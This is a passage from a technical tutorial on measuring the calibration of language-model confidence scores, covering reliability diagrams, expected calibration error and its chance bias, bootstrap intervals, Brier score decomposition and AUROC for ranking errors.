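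Both apply to one bin at a time. If the model is calibrated, each point has about a 5% chance of falling outside its 95% range, so the chance that at least one point does is about 23% with five bins and 40% with ten. A single point just outside the band is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, while three neighbouring points well below it, as in the example, are much stronger evidence.

The calculations also assume that the answers are independent. Several answers to the same question usually are not, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Suppose the 400 answers in the top bin were four samples for each of 100 questions, and the model got either all four right or all four wrong. The bin would then contain only 100 independent results, and the interval would widen from 0.81–0.88 to 0.77–0.91. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability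 diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, showed with simulations that a similar problem arises in weather forecasting, where one hour's wind resembles the next hour's. For language models, a practical remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together, and calculate the interval from the resampled accuracies.

### Isotonic regression

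Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan propose a diagram in which the data determine the bins. It assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The bins are formed by *isotonic regression*, which starts with a separate group for each distinct confidence value, in increasing order. Whenever a group has a lower accuracy than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and calculates their combined accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never falls from one group to the next.

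In the earlier example, each row can be treated as a single confidence value, except the 0.75 row, which consists of the two groups at 0.72 and 0.78. In order, the accuracies are then 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.50, 0.72 and 0.85. The fall from 0.80 to 0.50 breaks the rule, so the algorithm merges those two groups, giving an accuracy of 0.65. Because 0.65 lies between 0.60 and 0.72, the algorithm stops.

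A merged group appears on the diagram as a horizontal segment, which works as an automatically chosen bin. In the Niamey data, one leading system's forecast probability was the share of its 52 weather simulations that had rain. Isotonic regression assigned a rain frequency of 12.5% to all forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% to all forecasts between 40% and 81%.

The result is reproducible because the tester doesn't choose the bins. The paper also notes that no other binning fits the outcomes better if accuracy isn't allowed to fall as confidence rises. The curve approaches the true one as the number of answers in the test grows. Halving the error requires about four times as many answers when the confidences take only a few distinct values, and about eight times as many when they vary continuously.

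The assumption can hide a real fall in accuracy. The fall from 80% to 50% in the example is much too large to be chance, yet the isotonic curve replaces it with a flat segment. A language model could produce such a fall if it is especially confident about popular misconceptions. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats horizontal segments as signs of poor reliability for this reason, but a segment may also come from noise in a small sample. Plotting the raw accuracies behind the isotonic curve helps to distinguish these causes. The curve can also mislead at its ends. If the single most confident answer is correct, the curve ends at 100% accuracy however unreliable the model is just below that confidence.

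### Kernel smoothing

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a moving average. The estimated accuracy at confidence c is

Σ K(c, cᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ K(c, cᵢ),

where cᵢ and Yᵢ are the confidence and label of answer i, and the weight K gets smaller as cᵢ gets further from c. They use a bell-shaped weight, proportional to exp(−(c − cᵢ)²/2σ²), with an adjustment near 0 and 1. The *bandwidth* σ controls how far the average reaches.

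With σ = 0.05, an answer 0.1 away from c gets about 14% of the weight of an answer at c. If every answer in the example had the mean confidence of its row, the smoothed accuracy at 0.85 would be 0.74 instead of 0.72, because the large and more accurate group at 0.95 pulls it up. Doubling σ would raise it to 0.76. Smoothing removes the jumps at bin edges, but too large a σ hides real differences in accuracy.

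Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets the bandwidth automatically, in proportion to the calibration error it measures. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes it at 0.05, which makes the result easier to compare with bins of that width but slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees. A smoothed curve can cross a range of confidence that contains hardly any answers, and a plain line of constant width doesn't show this. Błasiok and Nakkiran's version makes the line thinner where answers are sparse and shades an interval around it, computed by resampling.

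### Reading the shape

The table shows the accuracies that five typical curves would have at three levels of confidence.

| Shape | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Overconfident |
| Above the diagonal | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Underconfident |
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Confidence unrelated to accuracy |
| S-shape | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 | Confidence too close to the middle |
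| Reversed S-shape | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Confidence too extreme |

These meanings depend on the axes. If a diagram has accuracy on the horizontal axis, overconfidence appears above the diagonal. If it plots the error rate against an estimated probability of error, overconfidence appears above the diagonal too, because the model makes more errors than it predicted.

An overconfident or underconfident curve that still rises steadily is often easy to repair, since the tester can replace each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence and check the result on new questions. This repair helps much less when the curve is flat. If 60% of answers are correct at every level of confidence, the only calibrated replacement is 0.6 for all of them, which produces the constant predictor from the first section. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly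 flat curve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model's stated confidences were mostly either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so the middle of the curve depends on few answers.

The two S-shapes are easy to confuse. In the ordinary S-shape, the curve is below the diagonal at low confidence and above it at high confidence. For example, answers given at 0.8 confidence are right 94% of the time and answers at 0.2 only 6% of the time, so both confidences should be further from the middle. In the reversed S-shape, the curve is above the diagonal at low confidence and below it at high confidence, so the confidences should be closer to the middle. A curve that is too shallow and crosses the diagonal can also come from grading errors, as the previous section showed, so it is worth checking a sample of the grades before attributing the shape to the model.

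Two models on the diagonal may still differ greatly in usefulness, like the constant and two-group predictors in the first section. The histogram shows this difference when one model gives every answer the same confidence, but a wide histogram does not prove that the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore recommend a separate plot for discrimination and another for overall performance.

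### Common failures with language models

The percentages that models state mostly fall on a few round values. Dai and Wang asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. If the diagram has ten equal-width bins, most of them will therefore be empty or nearly empty.

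Round values also tend to fall on bin edges. LLaMA-4-Maverick reported exactly 90 for 36% of its answers. A plotting program may put those answers in the bin from 80 to 90 or the bin from 90 to 100, depending on how it treats edges, and papers often omit this detail. The simplest remedy is to plot one point for each common value, with its count. When the confidences are whole percentages, the software by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan does something similar by default, plotting a dot for each value and a bar chart instead of a histogram. Asking the model for a number from 0 to 20 may also help. In Dai and Wang's test with LLaMA-4-Maverick, this reduced the difference between the two binning methods from 0.037 to 0.007.

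A related problem occurs when nearly all answers fall in the top bin. If 950 of 1,000 answers have a confidence above 0.9, the other nine bins share 50 answers, or about five or six each. Nine of the ten points then describe only 5% of the data but take up most of the diagram. The top point combines answers at 0.91 with answers at 0.999, although the predicted error rate at 0.91 is 90 times as high. Splitting the top bin at 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 would show this range in more detail, provided that each part contains enough answers.

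Connecting the points with a line makes bins with few answers look more informative than they are. If six of the ten answers in a bin are correct, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 31% to 83%. A dip or peak in a line through several such bins may be sampling noise.

Leaving out bins with few answers makes a neater diagram, but readers then need to know how many answers are missing. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to state a confidence before and after reasoning with models trained in other ways. Its diagrams omit bins with fewer than ten answers. If they use the same ten bins as the paper's calibration error, each curve leaves out at most 81 answers (nine bins of nine answers each). That is about 3% of the roughly 3,000 answers in the paper's main mathematics test, but it would be 40% of a test with 200. Drawing these bins in grey,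 with their counts and intervals, would keep the information without suggesting that the points are precise.

In the diagrams for two other datasets, Finlay and colleagues also drop a baseline called CoCA-lite, because its confidences all fall into one or two bins and cannot form a curve. The reason is sensible, but plotting one or two dots with their counts would have shown that the model gave nearly every answer a similar confidence. The paper's tables do include the baseline. On the mathematics test, the larger CoCA-lite model had a calibration error of only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, almost the same as guessing.

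Finlay and colleagues saved each model at several stages of training and selected one version by its calibration error and AUROC on the mathematics test. They then reported results on the same questions, so those diagrams may look somewhat better than they would on new ones. They did not use the three other datasets for selection, so those give a fairer test of the chosen models. On one of them, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they sampled 12 answers to each of 198 questions. Intervals that treat these as 2,376 independent answers would be too narrow.

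## Calculating a calibration error and judging its size

A reliability diagram shows where confidence and accuracy differ, and a calibration error combines those differences into one number. That number depends on the formula, the bins and the size of the test, so an error of 0.05 can be strong evidence of miscalibration in one test but could easily arise by chance in another.

### Four ways to combine the gaps

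Suppose that bin b holds n_b of the N answers, with a mean confidence of c_b and an accuracy of a_b. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |c_b − a_b|

The table calculates it for the 1,000 answers from the previous section.

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Share of answers | Gap | Share × gap | Share × gap² |
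|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.00200 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.026 | 0.00338 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.00400 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.096 | 0.00988 |

The ECE is 0.096, so confidence differs from accuracy by almost ten percentage points on average.

The *root-mean-square calibration error* squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives √0.00988, or 0.099. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives this formula with 20 equal-width bins and attributes it to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Suppose one model is off by 5 points on every answer, while another is off by 50 points on a tenth of its answers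 and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.05, but the root-mean-square error is 0.05 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. The root-mean-square error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins, so comparing one paper's root-mean-square error with another's ECE is misleading.

The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.13. It is useful when poor calibration in a single confidence range would be dangerous, but it can depend on very few answers. If a bin held only two answers, both wrong and given with 0.95 confidence, the maximum error would be 0.95 however well calibrated the model was on its other answers.

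The *signed gap* is the mean confidence minus the overall accuracy, 0.820 − 0.724 = 0.096. It needs no bins, and its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. It equals the ECE here only because every bin is overconfident. A different model might give half its answers a confidence of 0.8 and get 94% of them right, and give the other half a confidence of 0.2 and get 6% of them right. Its signed gap would be zero, but its ECE would be 0.14.

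### Errors that cancel inside a bin

The same cancellation can happen within a bin. In the previous section's example, the bin at 0.75 could consist of two groups of 100 answers, one underconfident by 8 points and the other overconfident by 28. In a single bin, these gaps partly cancel and add 0.020 to the ECE. Splitting the groups into separate bins raises their contribution to 0.008 + 0.028 = 0.036 and the total ECE from 0.096 to 0.112.

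Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, even with unlimited data, a binned error is never higher than the true one. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice as large.

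### Why a calibrated model does not score zero

Using more bins creates a different problem, because each bin then contains fewer answers. Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of n answers with a confidence of p. The accuracy in the bin varies by chance around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Since the ECE ignores the sign of each gap, chance differences above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. The average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

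expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 0.7 confidence, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.08 in a bin of 20 answers and 0.026 in a bin of 200. A benchmark of 200 questions split into ten bins averages 20 answers per bin, so even such a model is very unlikely to get an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero.

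Squared gaps have a similar bias. In a bin of n answers, the squared gap expected by chance is p(1 − p)/n. Weighting it by n/N leaves p(1 − p)/N, so every occupied bin adds about the same amount whether it holds five answers or 500. With N answers in B bins and confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ECE expected by chance is about 0.31√(B/N), and the root-mean-square calibration error is about √(B/(6N)).

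| Answers | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 20 bins | Root-mean-square error, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

These results are for a *perfectly calibrated* model. They are lower if the confidences cluster in a few bins or near 0 and 1. With the confidences in the 1,000-answer example, the ECE expected by chance is 0.020.

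The bias shrinks when the model is clearly miscalibrated. If the true gap in a bin is 0.10 and chance moves the observed gap by about 0.03 either way, nearly all observed gaps have the same sign and their absolute values average about 0.10. The ECE therefore overstates calibration error most for well-calibrated models, which makes them look closer to mediocre ones.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured the bias with simulations. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from those curves, so they knew each set's true calibration error. With 5,000 answers, the usual estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by two percentage points. With 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences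 were distributed.

They then tested how large a calibration error must be for a test to detect it reliably while wrongly flagging a calibrated model only 5% of the time. With fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 10%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. The exact thresholds apply to simulated, evenly spread confidences, but the results suggest that many small benchmarks have too few answers to distinguish a well-calibrated language model from a moderately miscalibrated one.

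### Reducing the bias

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers consistently gave less bias than bins of equal width. They also propose a method for choosing the number of bins from the data, which starts with two equal-count bins and adds more, stopping just before accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. For ten classifiers, they used each error measure to choose among three ways of adjusting the confidences. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers when they used the usual ECE, and for seven when they used the new method. However, like isotonic regression, the new method relies on accuracy rising with confidence.

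Another approach is to subtract the bias. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from meteorology that does this for the squared error:

debiased squared error = Σ (n_b/N) [(c_b − a_b)² − a_b(1 − a_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates how much chance adds to the squared gap in each bin. In the 1,000-answer example, subtracting it lowers the squared error from 0.0099 to 0.0088, and the root-mean-square error from 0.099 to 0.094. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins for the ordinary estimator, but only to the square root of the number of bins for the debiased one. With 16 times as many bins, the debiased estimator would need about four times as many answers, while the ordinary one would need about 16 times as many.

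The correction matters much more in a small test. Suppose the example had only 100 answers, with 5 of 10, 6 of 10, 13 of 20, 14 of 20 and 34 of 40 correct in the five bins. The ordinary root-mean-square error would be 0.105, but the debiased squared error would be −0.0004. A negative estimate means the gaps are no larger than they would typically be by chance, and testers usually report it as zero.

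A calibration error small enough to be due to chance doesn't prove that the model is calibrated. In this test of 100 answers, the mean confidence is 0.82 and the accuracy is 0.72, a signed gap of 0.10. If the model were calibrated, the signed gap would have a standard deviation of only 0.036, so 0.10 is good evidence of overconfidence. The signed gap detects it because it pools all the answers, while the other measures have to estimate five separate gaps. The signed gap is therefore worth checking first when there are few questions.

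The bias of the ECE has no equally simple formula, because the ECE uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues suggest a simulation that treats the observed accuracy in each bin as the truth, then repeatedly adds random noise of the size expected for that bin and recalculates the ECE. They subtract the average increase, which estimates the bias, from the original ECE. In the 1,000-answer example, this lowers the result from 0.096 to 0.094. They describe the method as a heuristic, and it corrects too little when the correction matters most. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed gaps are all noise. Adding equal noise makes them larger by a factor of √2 on average, so the method removes only about 41% of the bias.

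### Testing whether the error exceeds chance

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data (2026)* points out that the ECE gives the size of an error but does not show whether chance could explain it. A simulation like the one used for the consistency bands in the previous section can check this, but it tests the ECE instead of each bin.

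1. Choose the bins and the error measure before looking at the results, and calculate the observed error.
2. Keep the model's real confidences, but replace every correctness label with a simulated one, which is 1 with a probability equal to the confidence.
3. Calculate the error with the same bins, and repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. Report the observed error together with the mean and the 95th percentile of the simulated errors.

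In the 1,000-answer example, the simulated ECE would average about 0.020 and exceed 0.032 in only 5% of runs. The observed ECE of 0.096 is far above both values. By contrast, an ECE of 0.08 on 200 questions in ten bins would be weak evidence of miscalibration, because the earlier table gives 0.07 for a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences. The simulation also works for the other measures in this section and automatically accounts for how the confidences are distributed.

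Like the consistency bands, the simulation assumes the answers are independent. If the test has several answers to each question, a simple precaution is to run the simulation on one randomly chosen answer per question.

When many answers have exactly the same confidence, a tester can use the binomial distribution to check that confidence without simulation. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses the distribution to check how often prediction intervals contain the true value, and the same calculation works for stated confidences. If a calibrated model gave 100 independent answers at a confidence of 0.9, it would get between 84 and 95 right about 95% of the time. The tester would conclude that the confidence is wrong if the number fell outside this range.

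Some calibration tests guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms for any sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) develops one such test and another whose guarantee holds only as the sample grows. According to the paper, tests of the first kind are often too cautious, so they can miss real miscalibration.

### Confidence intervals

A test of whether the error is zero does not show how large it might be. The usual way to estimate a range for the error is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the error. When the calibration error is near zero, the whole interval tends to be too high, because the observed gaps already contain chance variation and resampling adds more.

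Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, confirmed in simulated tests of 100 cases that bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often than intended when that error was small. They instead use a debiased squared error and calculate its interval mathematically. With the bins fixed, the random variation in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the model is calibrated, but only to 1/√N if it is not, where N is the number of test cases. Their method allows for both possibilities, and its interval includes zero when the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model.

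The choice of interval changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Its estimated root-mean-square calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3% suggested that the model was miscalibrated, but the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it didn't rule out perfect calibration.

In a version revised in July 2026, Sun and colleagues also tested the stated confidences of four language models on 100 business ethics questions from MMLU. They calculated the ordinary ECE with 20 bins.

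| Model | ECE | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 37.3% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.9% | No |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.0% | No |
| Qwen-3-14B | 7.2% | No |

With 100 questions and 20 bins, a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would have an average ECE of about 14%, so an ECE of 14% on such a test does not show that a model is poorly calibrated. The three results do not establish that the models are well calibrated either, because a test this small would usually miss an error of several percentage points. A developer who wants to claim good calibration should therefore also report the upper end of the interval.

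The interval is valid only if the test questions are independent of the training data. Sun and colleagues broke this condition by adding training pictures to the test set of an image classifier that had almost memorised them. The measured error fell towards zero, because the classifier was nearly always both confident and right about those pictures. A language model trained on the benchmark's questions and answers could look well calibrated for the same reason.

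### Comparing two models

To compare two models on the same benchmark, a tester can bootstrap the questions:

1. Draw as many questions as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement. Some questions will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, include both models' answers.
3. Calculate each model's calibration error and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval.

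Keeping both models' answers to each question together matters because a difficult question tends to affect both models. Drawing questions separately for each model would usually make the interval wider than necessary.

The bootstrap cannot remove a bias that differs between the models. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 200 questions. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, so all its answers fall in one bin, and its expected ECE is 0.017. The other spreads its confidences evenly over ten bins, and its expected ECE is 0.07. Bootstrapping would reproduce this false difference of about 0.05. The comparison is more reliable when both errors are well above their chance levels. If they aren't, the tester should show each model's error next to its own simulated chance level and avoid ranking the models by ECE.

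### When an error is large enough to matter

With enough questions, even a tiny error becomes statistically significant, so its importance depends on how people use the confidence. In the first section's example, a wrong answer costs $100 and an expert review costs $10, so review is worthwhile below a confidence of 0.9. A user who applies this rule to the 1,000 answers reviews everything in the four lower bins, which is still the right decision when accuracy is lower than confidence. The user accepts the 400 answers at 0.95, but 15% of them are wrong, for an average cost of $15 per answer. Reviewing them would have saved $5 each, or $2,000 in total.

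Only the top bin's contribution to the ECE, 0.040 out of 0.096, affects this user's costs. Another model could have a much lower ECE and still cost the user more money if its errors were concentrated just above the threshold. When the threshold is known, the gap between confidence and accuracy for answers near and above it is more informative than an average over all bins.

### Tiny changes that cause large jumps

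A tiny change in the confidences can also change the ECE a lot. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, and half the answers are correct. Its ECE is zero. If the confidence rises to 0.501 for the correct answers and falls to 0.499 for the wrong ones, the ECE becomes 0.499, because all the answers at 0.501 are correct and all those at 0.499 are wrong.

A binned ECE depends on where the bin edges are. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of 0.499. Five equal bins put both groups in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives an ECE of zero. The Brier score, in contrast, barely changes, from 0.250 to 0.249.

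The jump is a property of the ECE itself, so more data would not remove it. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly where such discontinuities occur. The jump is justified in one sense, because anyone who could see the third decimal place could now identify every correct answer. But for a user who treats 0.499 and 0.501 as the same number, the confidence is as well calibrated as before.

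*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes judging an error measure by how well it tracks the *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving every confidence back to 0.5 would calibrate them.

The smooth ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran follows this idea. It replaces the bins with a moving average of the errors:

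smECE(σ) = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(t, cᵢ)(Yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1

K is the bell-shaped weight from the previous section, scaled to a total area of 1. At each point t, the formula averages the errors of nearby answers before taking the absolute value. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel if the answers' confidences are much closer together than σ, but not if they are far apart.

A wider σ allows more cancellation, so smECE(σ) never rises as σ increases. Błasiok and Nakkiran define the smooth ECE as the one value of σ at which smECE(σ) equals σ. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth ECE is about 0.02 instead of 0.499. If the predictions moved only 0.00001 from 0.5 in each direction, it would be about 0.002, so the measure approaches zero as the change does.

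The smooth ECE is provably at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. If the smooth ECE is 0.03, changing the confidences by an average of at most 0.06 would calibrate them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, so the distance could be as much as 0.05 even with a score of zero.

The smoothed diagram in the previous section averages the labels, but this formula averages the errors, Yᵢ − cᵢ, so that smoothing doesn't make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, averaging the labels produces a flat line at 0.5, while the smoothing spreads the confidences to either side. The average gap between the line and the spread confidences is about 0.8σ, whereas averaging the errors gives zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration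 metrics* (2025) describes a different measure, also called "smooth ECE", that averages the labels with a fixed width of 0.01.

Smooth ECE doesn't depend on bin edges, but chance still affects it. It can't be negative, so even a calibrated model will get a positive score in any finite test. The simulation described above can show how large that score is likely to be.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

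The Brier score also avoids bins and sudden jumps, but it measures discrimination as well as calibration. Murphy's decomposition shows how much each contributes. In this decomposition, all answers with the same confidence form one group. Group k has confidence c_k, accuracy a_k and a share w_k of the answers, and the overall accuracy is ā.

The derivation has two steps. By the calculation in the first section, the average squared error in group k is (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). Averaging over the groups gives

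BS = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² + Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k).

The last sum is the variation in correctness that remains inside the groups. It equals the total variation, ā(1 − ā), minus the variation between the groups, Σ w_k(a_k − ā)². Therefore

BS = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k(a_k − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The *calibration* term is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. *Resolution* measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. It lowers the score because these differences help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall accuracy and is highest when half the answers are correct.

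The two-group predictor from the first section gives a confidence of 0.9 to 60 answers and 0.4 to the other 40. It is calibrated, so its calibration term is zero. Its overall accuracy is 0.7, so the resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06 and the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The Brier score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. The table adds the other two predictors from that section and the 1,000-answer example, with each row of that example treated as a single confidence.

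| Predictor | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Two groups | 0 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Perfect ranking, wrong labels | 0.187 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.187 |
| 1,000-answer example | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.200 | 0.196 |

The last row shows that the 1,000-answer model's main weakness is that its confidence contains little information about which answers are right. Its Brier score is 0.196, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.724, the overall accuracy, would score 0.200. Recalibration cannot fix that weakness. It would correct the overconfidence that is obvious on the diagram, but this would lower the Brier score only to 0.186.

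When confidences vary within a bin, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. The missing part for each bin is the variance of the confidences minus twice their covariance with correctness. Small samples also inflate the calibration and resolution terms. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives a correction for the calibration term, which matches the one from meteorology that Kumar and colleagues study. The total Brier score is a plain average over the answers, so it needs no such correction and is easier to bootstrap than the ECE.

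### Choosing what to report

The Brier score is better for comparing several confidence methods on the same graded answers. The uncertainty term is the same for each method, so any difference in score comes from calibration and resolution. This term differs between models with different accuracies, so their scores are not directly comparable. The improvement over always guessing ā is 1 − Brier score / [ā(1 − ā)], which is only 2% in the 1,000-answer example. When the labels are sampled success rates, the Brier score also includes sampling noise.

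The ECE is more useful when someone will use the confidence as a probability, for example to calculate the expected loss from accepting an answer. It has the same units as the confidence, so an error of 0.10 is easy to interpret. However, choosing a method by ECE alone favours uninformative confidences. Suppose the two-group predictor reported 0.95 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. Its ECE would be 0.05, compared with zero for the constant predictor, but its Brier score would still be much better, at 0.153 compared with 0.210.

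Most evaluations should report both calibration and resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing a measure of sharpness, which is related to resolution, alongside the calibration curve. The paper found that smooth ECE plots alone made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods, because the plots did not show how much predictive information each method kept. Readers also need the overall accuracy, the number of questions, the binning method and the error expected by chance to tell whether an ECE of 0.05 comes from the model's miscalibration or from the size of the test.

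## Testing whether uncertainty ranks the errors

Some uncertainty scores are hard to turn into probabilities because they have no fixed upper limit. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated semantic entropy from the model's probabilities for its own answers and got some values above 100.

A tester could convert such scores into probabilities, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) does before calculating an ECE, but the ECE then depends on the conversion. For example, a semantic entropy of 0.50 becomes an error probability of 0.22 if we divide it by 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples, and 0.39 if we use 1 − e^(−0.50). Both conversions keep the answers in the same order, and ranking measures such as the AUROC use only this order.

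### Comparing pairs of answers

The table lists ten invented answers in order of semantic entropy. Six are correct.

| Answer | Semantic entropy | Correct? | Rank | Errors among the answers accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | Yes | 2 | |
| B | 0.00 | Yes | 2 | |
| C | 0.00 | No | 2 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| D | 0.33 | Yes | 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| E | 0.50 | Yes | 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| F | 0.61 | Yes | 6 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
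| G | 0.80 | No | 7 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| H | 1.03 | Yes | 8 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| I | 1.28 | No | 9 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| J | 1.37 | No | 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The AUROC of an uncertainty score is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with each tie counted as half a pair. Four wrong and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answers I and J have higher entropy than all six correct answers, and G has higher entropy than five of them, so 17 pairs are in the right order. The fourth wrong answer, C, ties with A and B, which adds 1. The AUROC is therefore (17 + 1)/24 = 0.75.

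The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of wrong answers above the threshold against the share of correct answers above it. In the example, three of the four wrong answers and one of the six correct ones are above a threshold of 0.7. The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

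The treatment of ties can change the result. The formula printed in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* counts only pairs in which the wrong answer has strictly higher uncertainty. It would give 17/24 = 0.71 here, and 0 instead of 0.5 for an uncertainty score that is the same for every answer.

Ties are common when models state their confidence as a percentage. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68, although only 3% to 13% of the stated confidences were below the top of the scale. To see how this can happen, suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If 130 of the wrong answers have low confidence and the other 870 answers all have the same high confidence, the AUROC is 0.72. The stated confidence distinguishes those 130 errors from the correct answers, but not the remaining 170.

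Chance matters too, especially when errors are rare. From a result by Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, the AUROC of a score without ties that has nothing to do with correctness has a standard deviation of about

1 / √(12 N a(1 − a)),

where N is the number of answers and a is the accuracy. With 200 answers, this is 0.04 at 50% accuracy and 0.07 at 90%. A useless score would exceed 0.6 in about 7% of tests at the higher accuracy. To compare two scores on the same answers, a tester can bootstrap the questions as in the previous section, or use the significance test that Walz and colleagues provide.

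### Easy questions, hard questions and pooled results

An uncertainty score can have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate good and bad answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes two questions with ten answers each, for which the AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. This would happen if nine answers to the first question and one answer to the second were correct, and if all answers to the first had the same low score and all answers to the second had the same high score.

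*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates the two abilities:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions.

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is 18/100, the AUROC within questions is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 81/82, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.9.

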